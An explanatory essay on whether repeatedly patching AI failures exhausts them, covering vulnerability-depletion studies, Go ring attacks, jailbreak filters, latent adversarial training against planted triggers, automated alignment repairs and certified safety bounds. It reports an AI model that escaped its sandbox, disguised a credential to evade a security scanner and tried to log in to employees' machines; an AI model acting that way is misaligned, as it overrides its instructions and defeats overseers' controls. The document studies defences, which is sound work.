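They prove that if each new failure has some fixed chance of discovery per round once it becomes possible, and if repairs work and last, then developers will eventually fix each failure with probability 1. But there may never be a time when no failures remain. For example, if developers work through an endless list in order, fixing one failure per round, they fix failure 500 in round 500, but after every round there are still failures further down the list.

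More realistically, suppose each update adds ten failures and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding each one. A failure then lasts 100 rounds on average, so about 1,000 are present at any time, and an attacker needs only one. The theorem is compatible with proofs that every fixed filter misses some attack, because here the defence keeps changing and the attack that gets through can change with it.

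Developers can still finish fixing failures in a part of the system that stays the same. Under the same conditions, there will be a round after which no input of up to, say, 1,000 tokens fails, even if longer inputs still do. However, developers discover some failures through incidents in real use, and fixing those prevents a repeat but doesn't undo the harm from the first case.

### Are there few flaws or many?

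Security researchers have long debated whether fixing flaws in ordinary software uses them up. They often rely on reliability growth models, which are curves fitted to the dates on which people found a program's faults. In the Goel–Okumoto model, people find faults at the rate

N b e^(−bt),

where N is the original number of faults and b measures how quickly people find each one. The expected number left is N e^(−bt), which is almost the same expression as N(1 − ε)ᵗ. But the theorem assumes a minimum chance of discovery, while the model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and estimates N and b from the data. If people find 100 faults in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third, the model implies that there were 200 and that 25 remain. If they find 50 every year, the data give no sign that the supply is limited.

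In his 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which flaws were found in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no reliable one. He then grouped flaws from many programs by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. All 1,391 flaws together also showed a decline, but this was partly an artefact, because recent programs had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. Even on these favourable figures, the supply of flaws would take years to halve. The paper gives a half-life of two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another, while its fitted curve implies about 2.8.

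If flaws are that plentiful, fixing one leaves attackers with nearly as many as before. Publishing the fix may help them, since many people are slow to install it. A large number of flaws also favours attackers because defenders have to find every one first. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw first is the attacker's search rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. If the defender searches 99 times as fast, that chance is only 1%. But if there are 1,000 flaws and the chances are independent, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one first.

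Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced each flaw back through the source code to find when it appeared, which Rescorla's database did not reliably record. Reports of flaws already present in May 1998 fell from 58 in the first half of their 7.5-year study to 28 in the second. This is fairly good evidence that the original flaws were being depleted, though slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. Ozment (2005) had estimated a faster decline from an earlier, smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

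Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. That figure deserves caution because they used Musa's logarithmic model. In the model's usual form, the number of faults found grows ever more slowly but without limit, so there is no finite total. They also had no measure of how hard people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the Apache Tomcat web server, the number of people fixing flaws changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A decline in reports could therefore partly reflect a decline in effort.

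OpenBSD also resembles the growing case, since 53 of the 140 flaws reported during the study came from later versions. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They concluded that both became more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

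### What AI added in 2026

In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that a search of Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes, and one with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had led to 271. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on the earlier pace of discovery would have been far too low, because the better tool could find flaws that earlier searches had almost no chance of finding.

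Similarly, a team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with older GPT models, 600 after improving the workflow, and 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws (WeLiveSecurity, 2026). APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) describes a kernel flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years until Mythos found it. Those years without a discovery were weak evidence that the code was sound, because human reviewers were unlikely to notice this flaw.

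Mozilla nevertheless concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Any program that stops changing has a finite number of defects, but there may still be too many to find. Mozilla's better argument is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and that the AI found no bug an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla warns that code written with AI could outgrow human understanding, which would weaken this argument. Root Evidence, a security company, disputes Mozilla's conclusion and expects some flaws to remain however good the tools become.

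The rising totals don't show whether fewer flaws remain, because the tools improved between searches. Researchers could learn more by running the same tool on the same code after each set of repairs and checking whether it finds fewer flaws. They could also estimate the total by comparing independent searches. If all flaws are equally easy to find and two searches each find 100, an overlap of 50 suggests about 200 flaws in total, while an overlap of one suggests about 10,000. Neither Mozilla nor WeLiveSecurity reports the overlap between searches.

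Faster discovery also puts more strain on repair. The Arizona team found flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, cites Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. These figures mostly concern installing fixes, not writing them. Sistany also argues that teams tend to do the easier repairs first and postpone those that require changes to a system's design, so the flaws left unfixed are not a random sample. A team that repairs 60% of its flaws may therefore remove much less than 60% of the danger.

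### A count of repairs

Suppose two companies have each fixed 500 failures in their models. The first model started with 510 failures and the second with 50,000. The companies' records could look identical, although the first model has 10 failures left and the second has 49,500. A high count of fixed failures can result from thorough testing or a poor model, and a low count can result from very little testing. The 500 failures might also all be of one kind, in which case one broader fix could have replaced the 500 separate ones.

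The count does not appear in Majumdar and Chavan's bound, which depends only on N, ε and t. Developers can learn more from the count if they know something about the search that produced it. If testers using the same tools and effort find 100 failures, then 50, then 25, that is some evidence that failures are running out, at least those that the tools can find. The share of planted flaws that testers find can help in a similar way.

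### Clean tests of the old version

A repaired model is a new system, so a bound on the old version's failure rate doesn't automatically apply to it. Suppose the old version gave a million acceptable answers, which bounds its failure rate at three in a million, and developers then retrained it to fix a failure found elsewhere. To use that bound for the new version, they need an assumption about how the two versions' failure rates are related.

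One possible assumption is that the new version answers at most a share d of queries differently. Its failure rate is then at most three in a million plus d. Developers could estimate d by giving both versions the same queries with the same random draws. If they compared 10,000 answers and found no differences, the 95% upper bound on d would be three in 10,000. The combined bound would be 303 in a million, about 100 times looser than the original, and would hold with at least 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong. To stay close to the original bound, they would have to compare around a million answers, as many as in a fresh test, and would only avoid grading the identical ones. Retraining may also change the wording of most answers, which would make d too large to be useful.

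The problem is easier if the repair is a separate filter that can only replace an answer with a refusal. Such a filter can't add a harmful answer, so evidence gathered before the repair still applies unless a refusal is itself a failure. Developers who add new filters without removing old ones also satisfy the retention condition by design, but the model may then refuse a growing number of harmless requests.

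Majumdar and Chavan propose keeping two lists, one of known attacks that every new version must block and one of harmless requests that it must allow. Their demonstration checks these requirements automatically. Passing shows only that a version handles the listed cases correctly, so claiming protection against a whole family of attacks needs a separate argument. If a model's answers vary, one successful retest of a repaired input is not enough either. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that input is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without a failure.

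### The conditions applied to a retrained network

Random testing can meet the discovery condition for a neural network, but it would take too long to be useful. Testers who draw 100 tokens at random have about a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of hitting any particular input of that length. If all those inputs might fail, the formula requires about 10⁵⁰³ rounds. Testers can search more cleverly, but they still have no chance of discovering a failure on an input that their method never tries. Testing also can't reveal a failure that disappears whenever the model detects a test, although someone might discover it in real use.

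Repair is possible if it means making the probability of eliciting a failure lower than a set threshold, but the failure can still occur. An input that elicits the failure once in 2,000 attempts on average counts as repaired under a threshold of one in 1,000, yet an attacker who tries it 2,000 times has a 63% chance of success. A lower threshold gives better protection but takes more samples to check.

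Retention is the hardest condition to justify. Programmers who fix a function in an ordinary program can usually see which other parts depend on it. In a neural network, the same parameters contribute to answers on many subjects, so training on one failure also changes parameters that other answers rely on. Emergent misalignment is an extreme example. Developers can include old failures in later training, but this doesn't guarantee anything about failures they never found or inputs the model used to handle correctly.

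Even a small loss of retention prevents the failures from running out. Suppose there are 1,000 possible failures, and in each round developers find and repair any given open one with probability 0.01, while the update reopens any given repaired one with probability 0.001. In the long run, the share of failures that are open settles at

0.001/(0.001 + 0.01),

or about 9%. Around 91 failures would then be open at any time, and more rounds at the same rates would not reduce that number.

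Shared parameters could also make repairs more effective, because training on a few hundred examples might remove thousands of similar failures that nobody had recorded. Only experiments on patched models can show how many other failures a repair removes and what else it changes.

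## What happens in practice when known failures are patched?

Go programs are good for studying repairs because a lost game is a clear failure that needs no grader to identify. The best programs also play far better than any human, so a general lack of skill can't explain their mistakes. With language models, it is harder to measure whether a patch stops the original failure, stops related ones, or causes new ones.

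### Go programs and the ring attack

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version that used 4,096 visits, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

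The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo then misjudges how vulnerable the ring is and loses it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do this by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Novices can easily learn to avoid the trap, so one might expect a superhuman program to learn this too.

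From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions containing such rings. The original attacker never beat the patched program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against that program, it won 92% of games. This further training used only 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the new strategy was a slight variation on the old one.

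The attacks won less often when KataGo searched more, but they still worked at search settings far above those needed for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences.

| Defence | Games won by older attackers | Games won by newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written ring positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, and 56% at 65,536 visits after the developer added more positions |
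| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits for one attacker, 42% at 65,536 visits for another |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The nine-round experiment resembles the procedure in the repair theorem. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo until it usually beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. KataGo retained what it had learned, since the final version still beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But the attacker always found another ring that worked. To a human, the rings differ only slightly in size, position and contents, and all are about equally easy to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings instead of rings in general, so it had many separate failures where people would list a single failure mode.

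The rounds of training did make KataGo harder to attack. The attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many attacks the researchers could cover.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to rings, and even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won a few games. The researchers now suspect that the cause is training by self-play or deep learning more generally.

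One attacker found a different kind of failure, which training on ring positions could hardly have prevented. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues still think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough attacks, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. It is hard to tell from their results how many attacks would be enough.

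### Blocking a class of attacks from one example

Developers can put a separate filter in front of a language model and retrain the filter whenever a new attack appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed relying on this instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack from the start. They studied six types of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. For each type, they took one successful example and had a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks. They then trained a filter to tell these attacks from harmless queries.

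Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of the observed types by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of new variants of those types by 93.6% (more than 15-fold). In one case, the filter had trained on requests in two simple codes, and the test used Morse code.

If an attack originally worked half the time, these reductions would leave success rates of 0.2% for the observed type and 3.2% for the variant. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once with the observed type and a 96% chance with the variant. So the filter is good at stopping people who copy a known attack but may only delay someone who modifies it and keeps trying.

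A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to block, also did well on the observed types, but its performance dropped much more on the variants. Generating more artificial attacks greatly improved the trained filter, which suggests that it was learning something broader than the wording of one example.

Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and each belonged to one of the six types the filter had already seen, so the results don't show how well it would stop a new type. The approach also depends on someone recognising a successful attack afterwards. The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. However, the harmless queries in its training and test data came from the same collection, WildChat, so other users might see more refusals.

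### Making attacks more expensive

Developers can also design a filter to detect the content they want to keep from attackers, instead of known attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one filter for queries and another for answers, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Developers can update the rules when they learn of a new threat.

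*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in later tests of the filters. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the query. The researchers replaced the filters with a single one that reads the answer together with the query, rather than training the old ones on examples of both attacks. This addresses the reason both attacks worked, and it is probably a better repair than adding examples, which is what KataGo's developer did.

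Testers were paid to find a single attack that would work on eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if, on more than five of the questions, it produced answers that met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Testers' queries | Attacks per million queries |
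|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for queries and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| A cheap first filter, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The rate of discovery fell by half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally robust and each query had the same chance of success, the second would still do at least this well about one time in four. The time needed to find an attack is further evidence of improvement. Four attacks on the separate filters worked on all eight questions, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find each one. The only such attack on the single filter took 100 hours. Paid testers found no such attack on the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

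Cunningham and colleagues then added a check of the model's internal activity and cut the computation needed for the single filter by a factor of 40. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking this final version without finding an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such attack per 570 hours of similar work. This is a useful deterrent, but a determined group could spend that much time. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system, so the extra protection did not require more refusals.

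The tricks that get past a filter also often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without an attack, but only 49% and 32.3% when the researchers applied two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive poor advice. But the size of the loss varied, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

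Researchers who tested published defences reported in 2025 that attackers could defeat most of them by adapting to each one. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and they do not claim that theirs is an exception in principle.

### Training against failures that nobody has found

The patches described so far start from a known attack or a named kind of forbidden content. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried to repair failures without knowing which inputs cause them.

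In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for small changes to an input that make the model fail, then train it to give the right answer anyway. Suppose the first part of a network, f, turns an input x into internal activity, and the second part, g, turns that activity into an output. If y is the correct output, ordinary adversarial training looks for the change δ, up to a set size, that makes

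loss(g(f(x + δ)), y)

as large as possible. It then adjusts the network to reduce this loss. Latent adversarial training does the same with

loss(g(f(x) + δ), y),

so the change applies to the internal activity instead of the input.

This could help with hidden triggers. Suppose someone has trained an image classifier to give a wrong label whenever a certain small patch appears. Testers who don't know the patch are very unlikely to try it. But the patch works by changing the network's internal activity, and a search over such changes might find a similar one without finding the patch itself. Training would then teach the rest of the network to give the right label despite that change. However, some of the changes found may not correspond to any real input, and training on those guards against something that cannot happen.

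Casper and colleagues planted eight triggers in an image classifier, four of them patches and four natural features of images. They then trained the classifier further on clean images, using either latent adversarial training or ordinary adversarial training. They tested the resulting models on the triggers and on 18 types of attack that neither method had used in training, and measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for both the new attacks and the patches, but only 1.5% more for the natural features.

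The advantage was also small for a text classifier, at 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for planted triggers. Casper and colleagues report that latent training usually helped with text generation too. Still, the large gains in image classification are poor evidence that the method would help a language model as much.

Some of the repairs made the models more vulnerable. Most versions of the image classifier given ordinary adversarial training became easier to fool with the new attacks. With some settings, both methods made a language model more susceptible to its planted trigger. The developers could see this damage because they had known triggers to test against, which someone guarding against an unknown failure would not have.

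The researchers also chose which layer of the network to disturb by comparing accuracy and robustness across layers. Developers can repeat this comparison for known failures, but the best layer for those may not be the best for unknown ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training as a possible way to generate attacks on Go programs more efficiently, which would ease the bottleneck in their experiment.

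### Ten failures repaired by automated researchers

By 2026, researchers were automating the repairs. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used AI agents to try to fix ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and invented facts. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model and tested them for up to 48 hours.

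The agents were scored on three to five benchmarks per failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new model had closed. The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

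Chen and colleagues checked in three ways whether the repairs carried over. The top method beat the original model for all ten failures on another benchmark that the agents had never seen, and for almost all of them in simulated conversations run with Petri. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The Petri conversations are the cleanest check, because the researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further.

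All this evidence concerns new cases of the same underlying problem. Chen and colleagues chose unseen benchmarks that share a mechanism with the training benchmarks. Their deception benchmarks covered models that lie under pressure. Lying on instruction is a different problem, and they warn that a repair for one may not work for the other.

A smaller experiment shows that a single test of generalisation can mislead. The researchers had agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, and scored them on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the one reserved for testing generalisation in the main study. But of two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other.

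A higher benchmark score did not always mean a better result in conversations. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5. A method that had barely improved the benchmarks made the model more deceptive, raising the score to 8.1. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Mid-ranked methods already achieved most of the benefit, at least for the two failures the researchers examined this way.

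Chen and colleagues tested for side effects and rejected any method that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. They also had agents work on ten kinds of harm at once in two larger models. For these models, the researchers added checks for nonsense answers, evaluation awareness, an increase in any of the ten harms, and refusal of harmless requests.

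Refusals were by far the most common problem. On the smaller of these two models, they contributed to 69 of 73 rejections. The best accepted version had an overall score of 21.6%, while the highest-scoring rejected version reached 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten harms. For instance, it closed 43% of the gap for help with harmful acts, compared with 9% for the accepted version. A developer who measured only harm would have chosen the rejected version. The ten harms conflicted with one another less than one might expect, since about a third of the 340 versions tested improved on all of them.

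In another run, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agents were optimising the same Petri audit that produced these figures. The study did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training, and its capability checks would miss damage to skills they did not cover.

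The agents could repair these failures because ways to measure them already existed. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as the first weakness of their approach. They suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, but have not yet tried it.

### Does OpenAI's repair treat a symptom?

Patches to a model in use are harder to assess, partly because developers change several things at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began using the model internally, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

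In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up when it did. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential it was using and said it was doing so to get past the scanner.

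OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to behave better, partly by improving its ability to retain instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

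OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release a model to a few users, watch it closely, and be ready to stop. It also says that better results on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use, so the retraining apparently helped somewhat.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but argued that the repair did not fix the main problem, which was that the model pursued its task even when this meant breaking its instructions. He doubts that it had just forgotten them. The scanner case supports this doubt, because the model explained what it was getting around. He accepts monitoring as one layer of protection, but expects more capable models to find new holes after developers close the current ones. He also objects that OpenAI did not explain how it would catch behaviours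 it hadn't anticipated.

Measuring how often the model tries to get around a restriction could settle much of this disagreement. If retraining removed the cause, attempts should be rare even on tasks unlike the original incidents and with no monitor to stop them. OpenAI's replay could not show this because it used situations where the model had already misbehaved and measured what the safeguards caught. A model that tried just as often but was caught nearly every time would have passed. Mowshowitz can't show that the tendency is unchanged either, because OpenAI published no rates for attempts before and after the retraining.

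Within days of this account, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The attack suggests that at least some of the company's models would still work around barriers when nothing stopped them. It happened in a test that ran without product safeguards, so it was not a failure of the new monitor.

### Which patches carried over?

How well a patch appears to work depends a good deal on who chose the new cases. KataGo's first patch looked perfect against the old attacker but poor against one that could adapt. Rapid Response and the automated repairs worked well on new cases, but researchers had selected those cases and no opponent was studying the repaired system. The constitutional classifiers faced people who could adapt, and the improvement was that attacks succeeded at a lower rate and successful ones took longer to find. This improvement came from giving the filter information it had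 lacked, which may be why it held up better than training on more examples did in Go.

Latent adversarial training comes closest to a patch for unanticipated failures, though its clear successes were with images. None of these experiments measured whether a patch reduced the total rate of unanticipated failures in ordinary use. Developers could test this by running the old and new versions of a model on the same real conversations and checking the answers for any breach of the model's rules, not only the kind they had just patched.

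## Can any method guarantee that no unforeseen failure remains?

A patch that does well in experiments may still miss the next attack, so some researchers try to prove that certain failures can't happen. They have done so for language models, but each proof covers only what its designers specified beforehand. Other researchers have proved that certain kinds of safeguard will always miss something. Developers can also limit the damage a model can do when it fails.

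### What a guarantee has to fix

A guarantee needs a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and an exact description of the system. One can try to prove a claim such as "This version of the model, given any of these 300 prompts and limited to 16 tokens, reveals an email address from this list less than 10% of the time," though it may be false. "The model never deceives anyone" can't be proved because it doesn't specify the inputs, the property, or the system precisely enough.

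The description of the system has to include settings that are easy to overlook, such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound for the first setting would not carry over to the second.

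A guarantee can only cover a property that a grader can decide. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that harmfulness has no complete formal definition. Every evaluation therefore uses a fixed grader, and any guarantee is relative to that grader, which may not recognise an unanticipated failure.

### A certificate against added text

In 2023, attackers could get GPT-3.5 to comply with most harmful requests by adding about 20 tokens of apparent nonsense. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues responded with erase-and-check, which they describe as the first defence against such prompts with a provable guarantee (*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, 2023).

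In its simplest form, the program runs a safety filter on a prompt, then repeatedly deletes the last token and runs the filter again, until it has deleted a set number of tokens, d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose that d is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a request that the filter would have flagged. After 15 deletions, only the original request is left, and the filter flags it, whatever the 15 tokens were and whether or not anyone had seen such an attack before.

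The guarantee therefore covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they only add text of a limited length and the filter recognises the original request. For any set of harmful requests,

share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of original requests flagged.

Kumar and colleagues could calculate the right-hand side without creating any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, and the certificate doesn't cover the 8% it missed. A smaller filter that they trained for the task, based on DistilBERT, flagged all 120 of its test requests. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with missing up to 2.5% of similar requests.

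Erase-and-check's guarantee against text added to a harmful request depends on how well its filter detects harmful requests without such additions. An attacker can still reword the request instead. The reworded version counts as a new original, so the guarantee helps only if the filter recognises it as harmful.

The number of checks required depends on where the attacker may add text. The following figures are for protecting a 100-token prompt against 20 added tokens.

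| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions of the prompt to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,800 |
| Anywhere, in separate pieces | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

In the last case, Kumar and colleagues tested protection against at most six added tokens, and checking each prompt took 28 seconds even with the smaller filter. More checks also make the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. This was a problem for the Llama 2 filter, but the smaller one still passed about 98% of harmless prompts when it guarded against an added block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt.

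A faster version checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of the attacks in one test, but it doesn't guarantee detection, because it may skip the one shortened prompt that would reveal the attack.

### Bounds over a family of prompts

According to Wadhwa and colleagues, researchers have since developed statistical certificates for bias, long conversations and agents' choice of tools. These certificates bound how often a failure happens within a specified family of inputs, but do not rule it out.

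It is easier to prove that a model can fail than that it can't. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers to one prompt and add up the model's probabilities of producing them. If the search finds three answers with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.0001, the model's failure rate on that prompt is at least 0.0015. This lower bound holds however the search found the answers, provided that the grader correctly judged them harmful. But the method gives no upper bound, because any answer it did not examine might also be harmful.

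BEAVER computes both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. It builds a tree of possible answers, starting with the most probable, and tracks how much probability it has not yet examined. Suppose it has found acceptable answers with 60% of the total probability and failures with 15%, leaving 25% unexamined. The failure rate must then be between 15% and 40%, and further search can only narrow this range.

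Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five open-weight models. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts at random from a large family that combined requests with adversarial system prompts. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of failing on it. In the privacy task, a failure was an answer containing one of 3,294 leaked email addresses. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in this family were risky for each model. In the insecure-code task, the figure was at least 27% for every model and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.

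These results are good evidence that the models are unsafe in these settings, but the method is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, BEAVER classed 103 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and left 143 undecided, so the number of risky prompts could be anywhere from 103 to 246. "Safe" here means only that the model fails at most 10% of the time, and at that rate the invented assistant could fail 100 million times a day.

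The answers in these tests were also at most 32 tokens long, which is a sentence or two. Checking one prompt took about two minutes in the code and toxicity tasks, and the number of possible answers grows extremely fast with length. Wadhwa and colleagues' method, like Nazeri and colleagues', needs the model's token probabilities, which outside auditors often lack.

Safety guarantees are harder to give for whole conversations than for single turns. If a proof shows that each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all 100 turns of a conversation are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by grouping conversations into typical modes and tracking how the safety margin changes between turns. In its experiments on six language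 models, the observed safety was better than the certified bounds, but this tests the bounds only on the conversations that the researchers tried.

### Undiscovered violations in formal models

Engineers can prove more about systems that they can describe completely. In *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) studied ten such systems, including protocols for wireless networks and for signing contracts. They represented each one as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a system moves between states with given probabilities and some choices are left open. Some of the probabilities depend on uncertain conditions, such as how often a network loses messages. The researchers wanted to find the conditions under which a system would break one of 28 stated requirements.

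For each requirement, Chi and colleagues test a sample of conditions and fit a simple formula that predicts where violations occur. The formula may miss some violations, so they drew 256 new sets of conditions at random for each system and checked them exactly. For 27 requirements, the formula missed no violations in this new sample, which gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the probability of a missed violation. For the other requirement, it missed one, and the bound is 4.1%.

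The rule of three would give a bound of 1.2% for a single requirement with no missed violations. The study's bounds are higher because Chi and colleagues make 84 statistical claims and want 97.5% confidence that all of them are true.

Chi and colleagues also calculate when to stop testing. If each random test has a chance a of revealing that the system violates a particular requirement, the chance that k tests all fail to reveal this is (1 − a)ᵏ. The same expression appears in the repair theorem, but here they can put a lower bound on a by sampling and exact checking. For these systems, 9 to 13 tests were enough to reduce the expected number of undiscovered requirements to 0.1.

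This comes close to a certificate for failures that testers have not yet found, but the only unknown is where they occur. The requirements are fixed in advance, and a program can decide exactly whether the system meets each one. The researchers chose a uniform distribution for the random conditions, which may not match actual use. Language models have no complete list of requirements, and most of their requirements have no exact checker.

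### What the impossibility proofs assume

Vassilev and a group of cryptographers have tried to prove that some safeguards can never be complete. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. He argues that any fixed set of guardrails will be unable to verify some truths about forbidden prompts, and concludes that some harmful prompts will always get through.

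The proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. The unprovable truth concerns the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A system that refuses every prompt lets nothing harmful through, so the theorem alone can't show that every policy will miss some harmful prompt. Vassilev's practical argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous enough that people can express the same intention in endless ways, and a finite list of rules will probably miss some of them. He notes that his proof doesn't tell attackers how to find such prompts, and he recommends adding rules as people discover new attacks. Majumdar and Chavan similarly treat the result as applying to guardrails that never change.

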